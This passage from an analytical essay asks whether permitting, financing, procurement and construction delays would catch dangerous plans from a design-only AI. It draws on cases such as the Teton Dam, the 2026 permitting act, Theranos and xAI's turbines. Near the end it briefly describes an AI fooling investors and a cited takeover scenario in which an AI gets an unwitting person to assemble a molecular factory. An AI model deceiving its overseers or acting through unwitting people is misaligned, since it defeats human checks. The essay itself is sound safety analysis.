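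The Bureau began filling the reservoir in October 1975. Heavy snowmelt the next spring made the water rise several times faster than the usual limit of a foot a day, and the main outlet, which could have lowered it, was not finished. On the morning of 5 June 1976, workers saw muddy water coming from the right side of the dam and sent bulldozers to plug the hole, but the dam collapsed just before noon. Eleven people died, and the government paid more than $300 million in compensation. An independent panel of engineers concluded that water had flowed through cracks in the rock and washed away the silt in the trench, and that an earthquake was not involved.

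The Passage and Delay premises both held, since the dam went through Congress, an environmental review and two courts, and nearly twelve years passed between its authorisation and its collapse. Notice held only in part. The Bureau knew about the cracks but thought it had dealt with them, and the outside geologists were worried about something else. Stopping failed most clearly. The Survey's geologists could only write to the Bureau, which was reviewing its own project. The judges could have ordered a better impact statement, but nobody had asked them to rule on the rock. By the last morning everyone could see the danger, but the Bureau had no practical way to empty the reservoir in time because the outlet was unfinished.

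The dam also shows that lawsuits are an unreliable safety measure. If the conservation groups had won, the Bureau would have had to write a longer statement, and somebody might, by luck, have asked about the cracks while writing it.

### Deadlines and deference, 2023 to 2025

Congress set the first general time limits for environmental reviews in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023. An agency has two years to finish an impact statement and one year for an assessment. It can extend these deadlines in consultation with the applicant, but the applicant can go to court if the agency misses them. The act also limits most statements to 150 pages, not counting appendices, and allows companies to prepare their own reviews under an agency's supervision. A company with a design-only AI could therefore use it to draft both the plan and the environmental review.

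In April 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations, including a requirement that agencies consider catastrophic effects when information was incomplete. Agencies had to do this even if the probability was low, as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. Individual agencies can keep such a rule in their own procedures, but it is no longer required across the government.

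A month later, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court limited how closely judges may scrutinise environmental reviews. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal board that regulates railways approved it after writing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the board had not properly considered the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. All eight participating justices voted to reverse that decision. The majority held that courts must defer substantially to an agency's decisions about what to study and in how much detail, and that agencies need not analyse the effects of separate projects. It added that a flaw in a statement does not by itself justify cancelling an approval, unless there is reason to think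 the agency might have refused the project after a better review.

A good argument for this ruling is that an agency required to trace every indirect effect can never finish its review. But the danger in Wentworth's fusion generator was indirect, since the harm would come from what other people did with the design. Appeals courts had already disagreed about deliberate misuse. One held in 2006 that the NRC must consider terrorist attacks in its environmental reviews, and another held in 2009 that it need not. After *Seven County*, an agency that leaves such questions out is in a stronger legal position.

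### The act of December 2026

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) became law nine weeks after it was introduced. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored it. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). President Trump signed it two days later. Its supporters included business groups, fossil fuel and renewable energy companies and many unions, according to Geman's *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law* (2026). Many large environmental groups lobbied against it. The sponsors rewrote parts of the bill in November, so much of the earlier commentary describes provisions that have changed.

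Opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue over an environmental review. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo opposing the act's first draft, gave this change little weight because people who have followed a review can decide within 150 days whether to sue and already try to file quickly. The new limit would mainly affect someone who discovers a problem later, as would another rule that allows only people who took part in the comment period to sue. If an agency invites comments only at the start, an engineer who first sees the danger in the finished statement may have no right to challenge it. The participation rule does not apply if the comment period came before the act.

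The change to judges' powers is more serious. Judges who find a review inadequate can send it back to the agency for correction, but the project's approval "shall remain in effect" in the meantime, according to the November text quoted in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Bookbinder, 2026). Bookbinder argues that this removes the reason to do the review well. An agency could write two pages finding no significant effects from a coal-fired power plant, and a court could at most order more work, with no consequences for the plant. Sambhav Sankar of Earthjustice, an environmental law group, makes a similar argument in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (2026).

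Supporters think the loss is smaller. C2ES Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) is a letter from a climate and energy group that backed the bill, with a legal analysis of the Senate-passed text by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The lawyers point out that the act mostly leaves alone the remedies under other permitting laws. For example, a court could still cancel a reactor licence that it finds unlawful under nuclear safety law. The lawyers also expect agencies to keep writing meaningful reviews, because agencies will need the analysis to defend their permits against claims under those other laws.

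Cancelling an approval did not always stop a project even under the old law. In 2020 a federal judge found that the Army Corps of Engineers should have written a full environmental impact statement before letting the Dakota Access oil pipeline cross under a reservoir on the Missouri River. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's experts had warned that the leak detectors could miss a leak of up to 1% of the flow, or about 6,000 barrels a day. The judge cancelled the permit for the crossing and ordered the company to empty the pipeline. An appeals court upheld the cancellation but not the shutdown order, and the oil kept flowing during the Corps' review. For projects already in operation, the new rule partly confirms existing practice. It makes a bigger difference before construction, when stopping a project costs least.

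Under another provision, which Bookbinder quotes from the November text, agencies don't have to consider scientific or technical research published after they announce that they will prepare a review. Previously they had to consider whatever people submitted before the comment deadline, which could be years later. The new rule prevents new studies from reopening finished chapters, and agencies may still consider them. But it weakens one of the few benefits of waiting. If a laboratory showed during a two-year review that the reactor's alloy corrodes, officials could leave the finding out of the environmental statement. The finding should still matter in the NRC's safety review, which is a separate process with its own legal duties.

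### Fewer reviews and faster permits

BAAJA also reduces the number of projects that agencies must review at all. Johansson (2026), in *BAAJA and NEPA*, cites Congressional Research Service examples of newly excluded activities: certain gas pipeline work, geothermal tests, and small infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million. The R Street Institute (2026), in *BAAJA Blast Part 2*, a favourable analysis of the first draft, considers exclusions appropriate for replacing power lines and upgrading existing gas pipelines. That is reasonable where the work is familiar, and an excluded project still needs its permits.

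Unfamiliar designs are harder to fit into this scheme. In their summary of the November changes, the Democrats on ENR and EPW, the two Senate committees that wrote the bill, note that agencies can reuse the analysis of a "different but similar project". An AI-generated design might look like an existing plant in every respect except the one that makes it dangerous, which the reused analysis would not cover.

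Section 1403 appears to give agencies one year to decide on a project that needs neither an assessment nor an impact statement, with courts enforcing the deadline. Earthjustice (2026) warned that the wording is broad enough to cover workplace safety approvals and broadcasting licences as well as energy permits. Under the act, agency heads who cannot resolve a delay their agency has caused may also lose the right to travel away from their duty station. The November version added a title on nuclear licensing, with sections on hearing procedures and on deadlines for certain facilities.

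Agencies can make decisions faster without making them worse if they have enough staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must both authorise and provide the money to rebuild the agencies' capacity. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, so nobody can yet measure how much time the act will save or how much study it will remove.

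States can also stop projects. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a state can block a federal permit by refusing to certify that the project will meet its water standards, and some states have done this to pipelines. According to Bookbinder, a state that refuses must now show by "clear and convincing evidence" that no reasonable condition would solve the problem. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter agree that this standard is probably meaningful but call it "by no means insurmountable". A state that has only begun to suspect a danger would still struggle to meet it.

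### Withdrawing a permit under section 1401

The changes described so far apply before an approval or in a lawsuit about it, while Section 1401 limits the government's power to reverse its own approvals. Renewable energy companies wanted this limit because the Trump administration had been trying to undo approvals granted by earlier officials. Gallucci (2026), in *Trump admin finds yet another way to attack offshore wind*, reported in October that the government had asked a court to send back a construction permit for New England Wind, a project off Massachusetts. It had also sought to reconsider permits for Revolution Wind, which was already generating power. It is difficult to write a law that blocks a president who dislikes wind farms without also blocking an agency that discovers a dangerous flaw, because both can use the same legal tools.

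The section bars federal agencies from revoking, suspending, reopening or materially changing a permit in effect on or after 6 November 2026 if this would interfere with building the project or running it at normal capacity. The final version has several exceptions:

- Agencies may act on a court order.
- They may act to prevent harm to human health or the environment, among other things, but the harm must be "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate", and the response must be narrowly tailored to it.
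- They may take action "pursuant to any applicable law or regulation".

Another clause preserves the government's authority under other laws and treaties. Early criticism was so severe partly because the first draft lacked the reference to health and the environment, the exception for applicable law, and this clause.

Supporters and opponents disagree mainly about the exception for applicable law. Arnold & Porter's lawyers read it broadly. They think an agency can still apply general safety and environmental laws to a project, and that routine inspection and enforcement usually fall outside the section anyway because they don't change the permit. Earthjustice doubts that courts will accept this reading, because exempting any action under any law would make the strict test for immediate harm pointless, and judges usually avoid readings that make part of a statute useless. It expects years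 of litigation before the question is settled. In *Senate Bipartisan Permit Reform Bill Would Upend Many Environmental Laws* (2026), the Columbia law professor Michael Gerrard thought the first draft could prevent a future president from halting projects approved under the current one.

The wording of the exception and the clause preserving other authority both favour the supporters' reading. But even if that reading is right, an agency lawyer in 2027 will have no court decisions to rely on. Suppose the NRC learned from another plant that the alloy in the new reactor corrodes within twelve years. The supporters' reading would let the NRC suspend the licence under nuclear safety law. Under the opponents' reading, the NRC might have to show that the harm was immediate, which would be hard in year two. The company would have a strong incentive to argue for the opponents' reading in court.

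Financial risk adds to agencies' caution. Companies can seek relief if an agency breaks section 1401, and a neighbouring section lets them sue over a pattern of refusals for their type of project. The law professors estimated in their letter that developers could recover 50 to 100% of their construction costs that way. The November amendments made such claims harder by requiring companies to show bad faith and by extending the comparison with past decisions from five years to ten. An honest agency should therefore be able to defend itself, but it may prefer to wait for stronger evidence.

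The earlier formula, again with invented numbers, illustrates how much such caution could reduce the chance of stopping a dangerous plan. In its starting case, that probability is 0.31. If legal disputes lengthened the reaction time from six months to eighteen, it would fall to about 0.25. If the reaction time stayed at six months but the chance that a discovery leads to a halt fell from 0.8 to 0.5, it would be about 0.20. Reviewers would still find just as many dangers, and the official lead time would not change.

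### Time, notice and the power to stop

The changes since 2023 affect different premises of the buffer argument, and some affect more than one.

| Change | Shortens the time | Reduces what agencies must notice | Reduces the power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review deadlines of one and two years (2023) | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| *Seven County* (2025) | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Wider exclusions (2026) | Yes | Yes | Indirectly |
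| One-year limit on other decisions (2026) | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| Research published after a review begins (2026) | Indirectly | Yes | Indirectly |
| 150 days to sue, and only for commenters (2026) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approval stands while an agency corrects its review (2026) | Yes | Indirectly | Yes |
| Limits on withdrawing permits (2026) | No | No | Yes, by how much is disputed |

For a familiar kind of project, the deadlines are probably the least dangerous of these changes, though they get most of the attention, because much of the time they remove is waiting. An agency can also make up for weaker duties to notice problems by studying more than the law requires, but nobody outside the agency can similarly make up for a lost power to stop a project.

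How much this matters depends on which other laws cover the plan. A reactor has a specialist regulator that can refuse a licence on its own authority, so NEPA was never the main protection against a dangerous one. The engineered alfalfa was covered by much weaker protections. The Department of Agriculture regulated such crops only as possible plant pests, and once it decided this one posed no such risk, growers had to use NEPA to force a study of the spreading genes. Under the new rules, farmers could probably have kept planting the crop during the years that study took, and genes that have spread through other people's fields are very hard to remove. A new organism or material from a design-only AI could easily fall into a similar regulatory gap.

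## What lenders, buyers and builders check

A new organism or material that no regulator covers still needs money, equipment and people to make it. Lenders, buyers and builders supply these. Their engineers look at parts of the plan, and some of them can stop it, although they are not responsible for protecting the public from a bad design.

### How a project loan works

Companies often pay for power stations, pipelines and toll roads with project finance. The company behind the plan, called the sponsor, sets up a new company that owns only the project. Banks lend to the new company and rely on the project's income for repayment. If the project never works, they usually cannot recover the money from the sponsor, so they have good reason to check beforehand whether it will work.

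*Project Documentation* (Miller, Lin and Wang, 2002), a law firm's guide to these loans, describes how lenders protect themselves. They require the sponsor to put in some of its own money. They also want an experienced contractor who promises a fixed price and completion date and pays compensation for delays or poor performance, usually capped at 20–40% of the contract price. The borrower needs the lenders' consent to change any important contract.

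Lenders pay out the loan in stages. Before each payment, they expect the borrower to confirm that its earlier statements about the project are still true. They can stop paying or demand early repayment if the borrower breaks its promises or a government revokes a permit. This power does not depend on a regulator. But Miller and colleagues note that lenders usually rely on events named in the contract, even to suspend payments, and that borrowers can get long grace periods to fix operational problems. A banker who only suspected a problem with the reactor's pipe might have to keep paying.

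### The lenders' engineer

Bankers cannot judge a foundation or a gearbox, so they hire an independent engineer. The World Bank's *Technical Due Diligence Wind Power Project* is a sample brief for such an engineer, covering a 65-megawatt wind farm with 44 turbines.

The engineer has at most nine weeks before the lenders decide. Three are for reading the documents, one includes a site visit, and the rest are for writing and revising a report. The engineer checks whether the foundations suit local earthquake risks, reviews the loads on the turbines, estimates how long the main components will last, and looks for defects in turbines of the same model elsewhere. The long list of checks also covers the electricity forecast, grid connection, contracts, schedule, permits and financial model, with one line for the contractor's safety programme.

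During construction, the engineer certifies each request for money after checking the contractor's reported progress against the actual work. Under the brief, the engineer is expected to visit the site three times: for the foundations, during turbine installation, and for the final commissioning, when the finished equipment is tested before normal use. An outside engineer is especially useful on this project because the sponsor controls both the builder and the future operator, so neither has much reason to report bad work.

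This time is used for real examination, mostly before the large sums are spent. In the reactor example, a good engineer would ask where else the pipe's alloy had been used. If it had not been used anywhere, the lenders might demand more tests or a guarantee, or refuse the loan. Lenders' dislike of unproven technology may be the most useful safety feature of project finance, because it holds back unfamiliar designs even when nobody can identify a fault in them. But nine weeks is too short to redo the sponsor's analysis, so the engineer mostly tests the sponsor's assumptions and could miss an omission like the one in NuScale's table of accident effects.

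### Venture capital and companies with their own cash

Lenders' caution has the least effect on first-of-a-kind plants, where it would be most useful, because unproven designs usually get their money from other sources. TerraPower, for example, has relied heavily on Bill Gates, other private investors and a federal award of up to $2 billion. Miller and colleagues observe that companies with large cash reserves often avoid project finance because these loans cost more and are arduous to negotiate. The company's own managers and board then make the decision, and no outside engineer has to approve it.

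Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, expecting many to fail and a few to succeed enormously. Gompers and Gornall surveyed 885 of them for *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* and found that a firm considers about 100 opportunities for each investment it makes and formally checks about five. Fu and Taylor (2024), in *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, cite the survey's estimate that investors spend an average of 118 hours on checks per investment. Those hours, about three weeks of one person's work, have to cover the managers, the market and the price as well as the technology.

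Fu and Taylor used mobile phone locations to estimate how long investors and startup staff met in person before about 22,000 American deals. Investors spent 13% fewer hours in these meetings when twice as many other investors were meeting the startup, and 22% fewer when their own recent deals per employee doubled. The method misses video calls, so some checking may have moved online rather than stopped. Still, an investor who takes another month may lose the deal to somebody less careful. A cheap new reactor designed by an AI would probably attract many investors, which would give each of them a reason to hurry.

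### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed that its device could run accurate blood tests on a drop from a fingertip, but the device never worked reliably. The company raised more than $700 million from investors, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2018 announcement of civil charges, *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud*.

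In *USA v. Holmes*, the appeal judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2025) described how Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, hid this. Visitors gave blood and sat with a Theranos device that seemed to be testing it but was running an empty programme. Staff secretly tested some of the samples on other manufacturers' machines. Holmes also added drug companies' logos to favourable reports without permission, and investors took these reports as independent proof. Employees had warned both executives that the device kept failing its quality checks.

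Some investors tried to check. Brian Grossman's firm asked to speak to people at Walgreens, the pharmacy chain that offered the tests, and at United Health, an insurer. Theranos refused and the firm invested anyway, according to Courthouse News. Lisa Peterson, another investor, testified that asking too many questions about Walgreens would mean "we wouldn't be invited back to invest", as quoted in Financial Advisor's *How Elizabeth Holmes Lured Rich Families to Back Theranos*.

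Pfizer, which had the right expertise, did become suspicious of Theranos. It asked technical questions around 2008, and its representative later testified that he had found the answers evasive. Pfizer had no meaningful dealings with Theranos after that year, but its withdrawal protected nobody else. Theranos began testing Walgreens customers in 2013, and federal inspectors did not find until late 2015 that its laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy". One patient had received a false positive result for HIV. The premise of Notice held for Pfizer seven years before the inspection, but Stopping failed because a buyer who declines a product has no duty to warn anyone else.

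Theranos was a human fraud, and a design-only AI might never try to deceive anyone. If it did, its investors would be in a similar position to those in Theranos, because they would be judging the technology mostly from material the AI had prepared.

### Whose losses lenders look for

Miller and colleagues divide a project's risks into construction, operating, market and political risks, and treat each as a threat to repayment. They include environmental rules because breaking them can delay the project or raise its costs. This concern with repayment partly overlaps with the public's interest, since a burst pipe that could injure people would also shut down the reactor and stop its income.

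The overlap has limits. If the banks expect full repayment within ten years, a pipe that fails in the twelfth costs them nothing. Insurance against physical damage can also cover the lenders after a disaster. Even without it, they cannot lose more than they have lent. Suppose the banks have lent $6 billion, and a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm to the plant's neighbours. The expected harm is $500 million, but the banks' expected loss is at most $60 million, so they have much less reason to pay for a search for such flaws. They would have even less reason to worry about a harm like the one in Wentworth's fusion story, where strangers misuse the design and the plant keeps earning money.

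Some lenders consider more than their own losses. Many large banks follow the Equator Principles, a voluntary code under which independent consultants review the environmental and social effects of the riskiest projects. But the code treats "designated" and "non-designated" countries differently, as the Equator Principles Association's *Guidance Note on the Selection and Scope of Work* explains. In designated countries, which are mostly wealthy, it relies largely on national law. The United States is a designated country, so the review would add little to what American regulators already require of a reactor.

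Insurers can have better incentives. The Hartford Steam Boiler company has inspected boilers since the 1860s because it pays when they explode. But American law limits how much the nuclear industry has to pay the public after a reactor accident, so insurers do not bear the cost of the worst cases either.

### Tenders, specifications and acceptance tests

Once the money is available, the company's buyers write a specification for each part, stating, for example, the pressure and temperature a valve must withstand. Suppliers then compete in a tender by offering a price for meeting the specification. For parts that matter to nuclear safety, the buyer also audits the supplier's quality system, typically every three years. When a part is finished, engineers run acceptance tests at the factory and often again on site.

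Suppliers are well placed to notice some mistakes. A manufacturer that has made thousands of valves may ask why the drawings call for an alloy it has seen crack. But formal tenders can discourage suppliers from raising such problems, because the buyer may have to reject a bid that departs from the specification, even one that improves on it. Each supplier also sees only its own part of the plan. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people built and ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and most of them did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

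An acceptance test shows whether a part matches its specification. If the specification calls for an alloy that will corrode, a pipe made of that alloy will pass. This matters with a design-only AI, which could have written both the specification and the test procedure.

Even checks against a specification can fail or come late. In 2014, tests required under French rules found too much carbon, which can make steel brittle, in a forging similar to those in the new reactor vessel at Flamanville. Workers had installed the vessel earlier that year. The regulator eventually let the owner keep it, on condition that the lid was replaced later. A further audit of the Le Creusot forge, which had made the vessel's top and bottom, found irregular records for about 400 nuclear parts, some of them decades old.

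### Years in a factory queue

The longest part of procurement is now often the wait for a place on a production line. In July 2026 GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). The company wants the capacity to build about 24 gigawatts a year by 2028, and even at that rate the backlog would take nearly five years to clear. Its chief executive expects it to be "mostly sold out" through 2030, according to Benzinga's *GE Vernova Says It's 'Mostly Sold Out' Through 2030* (2026). Its competitor Siemens Energy is booked out until fiscal 2028, S&P Global reported in June.

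Many of these customers have not placed a firm order yet. Of the 21 gigawatts GE Vernova signed up in the first quarter of 2026, 19 were slot reservations, according to Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows*. A reservation holds a place in the factory's schedule until the customer makes a firm order, and it gives the factory's staff no reason to study the power station that will use the turbine.

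Waits for transformers are similar. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reported in May that high-capacity units could take up to four years. In a survey from the second quarter of 2025, Power Magazine reported average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect a power station to the grid.

By a rough estimate, most of the 128-week average wait for a transformer in 2025 was queuing. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average wait in 2021 at about 50 weeks. If that was long enough to design, build and test a transformer, about 78 of the 128 weeks, or 61%, were probably extra queuing. The true share may be higher, since the 2021 wait probably included some queuing too. However, the two averages may not cover exactly the same equipment. Factories test each large transformer individually,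 as the trade fair CWIEME Berlin points out, but testing takes only a small part of the wait.

A long queue for equipment can weaken the buffer. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* describes developers reserving production slots increasingly far ahead. If they pay large deposits before engineers or regulators have finished their work, they would lose more money by stopping, and nobody would have gained more time to study the plan. New factories, or AI that relieves shortages of equipment and labour, could remove most of this waiting with little loss of protection.

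### Twelve years to a new weapon

Weapons programmes are slow for different reasons. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programmes. The 43 major programmes that had delivered a first usable capability took an average of 11 years to do so. Those still in development with a published delivery date are expected to take just over 12.

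Engineers build and test prototypes during this time, so much more of it is spent observing the design than when a buyer waits in a factory queue. Poor test results, software faults and immature technology have caused delays. But the testers mainly check whether the weapon does what the military ordered, so a weapon could pass every test and still have a harmful side effect that the requirements didn't cover.

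Three programmes had been cancelled or were close to cancellation when GAO wrote its report. The Army ended its M-10 Booker armoured vehicle after more than seven years. The Navy cut the Constellation frigate from 20 ships to two after more than five years. The Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion. The Pentagon can evidently stop expensive plans, but GAO attributes all three decisions to development problems and long delays, and does not mention any danger to the public. Officials also have reasons to keep spending. A separate GAO report in June found that they try to commit money quickly so that another programme does not get it.

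The Pentagon's November 2025 reform strategy aims to deliver weapons faster. It would fit test plans to each programme's size and type, and could limit the technology assessment of some prototypes to how their parts work together. Whether this loses useful information depends on what engineers already know. The F-15EX fighter entered one of the Pentagon's fast routes with proven technology and reached full production within five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered these routes between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. GAO recommends developing such technology separately first. This would be safer as well as quicker, because engineers would learn about the technology before the Pentagon committed to a whole weapon.

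### Hold points and staged start-up

A hold point is a stage of construction at which work must stop until an inspector has checked it and signed off. For example, builders may have to wait before pouring concrete over reinforcing steel, because the concrete will hide the steel. At a weaker "witness point", the crew tells the inspector when the work will happen but may continue if the inspector doesn't come.

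These checks are good at finding work that departs from the drawings. In 2021, at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, NRC inspectors found that builders had not properly separated some safety cables from other cables. A fire or electrical fault could have spread between systems that were supposed to be independent, and the builders had to redo much of the work. But the inspectors were comparing the cables with an approved design, so they would have had no reason to object to the corroding pipe if the welders had fitted it as drawn.

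Commissioning can reveal faults in the design. Operators of a new reactor first fill the cooling system with water at high pressure to look for leaks. They then run the system hot without fuel, using heat from the pumps. Then they load the fuel, start a weak chain reaction, and raise the power in steps, checking the plant at each one. Workers loaded fuel into Vogtle's third reactor in October 2022, and in later tests they found that a cooling-system pipe vibrated too much. They corrected it before starting the chain reaction in March 2023.

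This sort of test catches faults that appear as soon as the equipment runs. It is much less likely to catch slow damage, such as the wear on San Onofre's steam generator tubes or the corrosion in the reactor company's pipe.

Deadlines can also cut into testing. Soviet officials put Chernobyl's fourth reactor into service in December 1983, before anyone had shown that its turbine, while slowing down, could power the cooling pumps until the back-up generators started. Operators were attempting this test when the reactor exploded in April 1986. The reactor's design and the way operators ran it that night did more to cause the accident than the test's delay. Still, a test after start-up can itself cause harm, so raising the power slowly limits the damage only if people complete each stage before starting the next.

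### Why a late project is not necessarily a safer one

Large projects usually take longer than planned, which might seem to enlarge the buffer. The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that 47.9% kept to their budgets, 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

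These figures measure the gap between a forecast and the result. Flyvbjerg attributes much of the gap to optimism and to promoters who keep their estimates low to win approval. If a company promises a plant in five years and takes nine, perhaps nine was always the realistic figure. The extra four years may consist of late deliveries, idle crews and contract disputes. Inspections do cause some delays, as with Vogtle's cables, but the size of an overrun does not show how much of it they caused. In Flyvbjerg's data, the average cost overrun was higher for the Olympic Games (157%) than for nuclear power stations (120%), though there is no reason to think engineers examine the Olympics more carefully.

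Falling behind schedule can also reduce the time for testing. GAO found eight weapons programmes that had postponed steps such as operational tests or production reviews without moving their delivery dates by a similar amount. That leaves less time to fix any problems found in testing.

The table brings the steps together, using the reactor company's approximate times for the loan negotiations, construction and commissioning.

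| Step | Typical duration | What people look for | Who can stop the plan | What the sponsor loses if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | A few days to over a year, with about 118 hours of checks | A chance of very high returns | Nobody alone, since another investor may pay | Development costs |
| Company's own cash | Weeks to months | Profit and fit with the business | The company's managers and board | Cost of the design work |
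| Project loan | A year or two, with about nine weeks of engineering review | Threats to repayment | Lenders, before signing and sometimes at later payments | Development costs at first, its whole stake later |
| Tender and supplier checks | Several months to a year or more | Price and ability to meet the specification | The buyer | Cost of the tender |
| Equipment queue | Two to five years for large turbines and transformers | Almost nothing | The buyer, by cancelling | Deposit and place in the queue |
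| Acceptance tests | Days to weeks for each item | A match with the specification | The buyer, by rejecting the item | Cost of a replacement and another wait |
| Construction | Four to more than ten years | Departures from the drawings | Inspectors at hold points, the regulator and the owner | Most of the money spent so far |
| Commissioning | Six months to a year or more | Whether the plant runs as designed | The operator and the regulator | Nearly the full cost of the plant |

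## Dangerous plans that the delay does not catch

Most of the projects described so far had to get through at least one slow step, such as permitting, financing or procurement, before they could do much harm. Some plans face no such step, and others get through every one with a danger that the same checks would miss even if they took longer.

### Plans that meet no slow gate

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. The fault was simple and unintended, and a bug in an automated checker let it through. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and many of them needed repair by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. In the earlier formula, P is zero here because reacting takes longer than the whole lead time.

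A physical plan can be just as quick and cheap if its product reproduces. In 1935 scientists in Queensland imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane, and they released the first young toads within months. The toads did little to control the beetles. Australia now has perhaps 200 million toads, which poison the native animals that eat them. The federal government banned further releases late in 1935, when toads were already living in the wild, and lifted the ban the next year. The scientists needed no bank loan, factory or scarce equipment, so the ordinary steps of implementation did not delay them.

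The law exempts some plans from needing approval. Since 1994 American companies have been able to sell dietary supplements without the FDA's approval. Sellers of ephedra, a herb people took to lose weight, therefore didn't have to run trials, and the FDA had to prove harm. The FDA proposed limits in 1997 and banned ephedra supplements in 2004, after receiving reports of 155 deaths.

A sponsor can also split a plan into parts that each look ordinary. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people with something to hide made several smaller deposits instead. Congress made this a crime in 1986. Regulators can work out the whole plan if they expect the trick and can see all the parts, but they are less likely to succeed when the parts go to different suppliers in different countries. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* describes an extreme example in which an AI orders biological molecules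 from commercial laboratories and persuades someone who doesn't know their purpose to combine them into a microscopic factory. Nobody knows whether such a factory is possible. A design-only AI could not place the orders itself, but its user could. Many suppliers screen orders against lists of known dangers, but this takes very little time and could easily miss a new danger.

A government working in secret can spend years on a plan without anyone independent examining it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, which only the people running it could have stopped. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat and did not admit the real cause until 1992.

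### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A sponsor may also start before completing a slow step such as permitting. In June 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI chose a site in Memphis, Tennessee, for its Colossus data centre. By the start of September it had 100,000 AI chips running there, and Musk said the whole job had taken 122 days, according to Fortune (2024). Gas turbines supplied part of the power, and the company ran them without first applying for an air pollution permit, as Fortune (2025) reported.

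The company says the turbines were temporary and therefore exempt. Local officials agreed, citing an exemption of up to 364 days. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and its lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center replied that no such exemption exists for turbines, and that the 364 days had run out anyway.

*Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit* (Hardiman, 2025) reports that the county health department approved 15 permanent turbines in July 2025, after receiving more than 1,000 public comments. Opponents appealed, arguing that xAI's earlier conduct should delay the permit. In December the county's air pollution board rejected the appeal by six votes to one. The company's lawyer had called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud", and most of the board agreed, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. By then the company had removed its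 temporary turbines, which numbered more than 30. It did so after receiving formal notice of a lawsuit, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI's Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi*.

The company then did much the same thing on a larger scale in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre. In July 2025 the state's regulator told xAI that it needed no permit, because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, reports that the company started with 18 turbines in August 2025, had 46 by May 2026 and reached 69 in July. It did not have to tell the state before adding more. The exemption treated each turbine as a small, temporary machine, although together they formed a large power station.

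In late July the regulator set a schedule for retiring the unpermitted turbines but let 13 run past the original 12 months, three of them by up to five months. The company had asked for more time because supply problems were delaying its 41 permanent turbines. Factory queues elsewhere delay the point at which a plant can do harm, but this one prolonged the use of turbines without permits.

The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups enforce its rules. Its lawyers argue that putting a turbine on a trailer doesn't make it mobile in practice. Each turbine is about 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the case. The NAACP's complaint (2026) also says that a permit would have required the best available pollution controls for a source this large, and that 27 of the turbines could emit over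 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. By October, with many more turbines on the site, Earthjustice put the potential emissions above 5,000 tons a year.

A rule that the Environmental Protection Agency issued in January 2026 contains support for both sides. In a passage the NAACP quotes, the agency wrote that it has historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. But according to another law firm, Clark Hill, the agency also suggested in the same notice that it could reclassify them, which would exempt them from this kind of permit.

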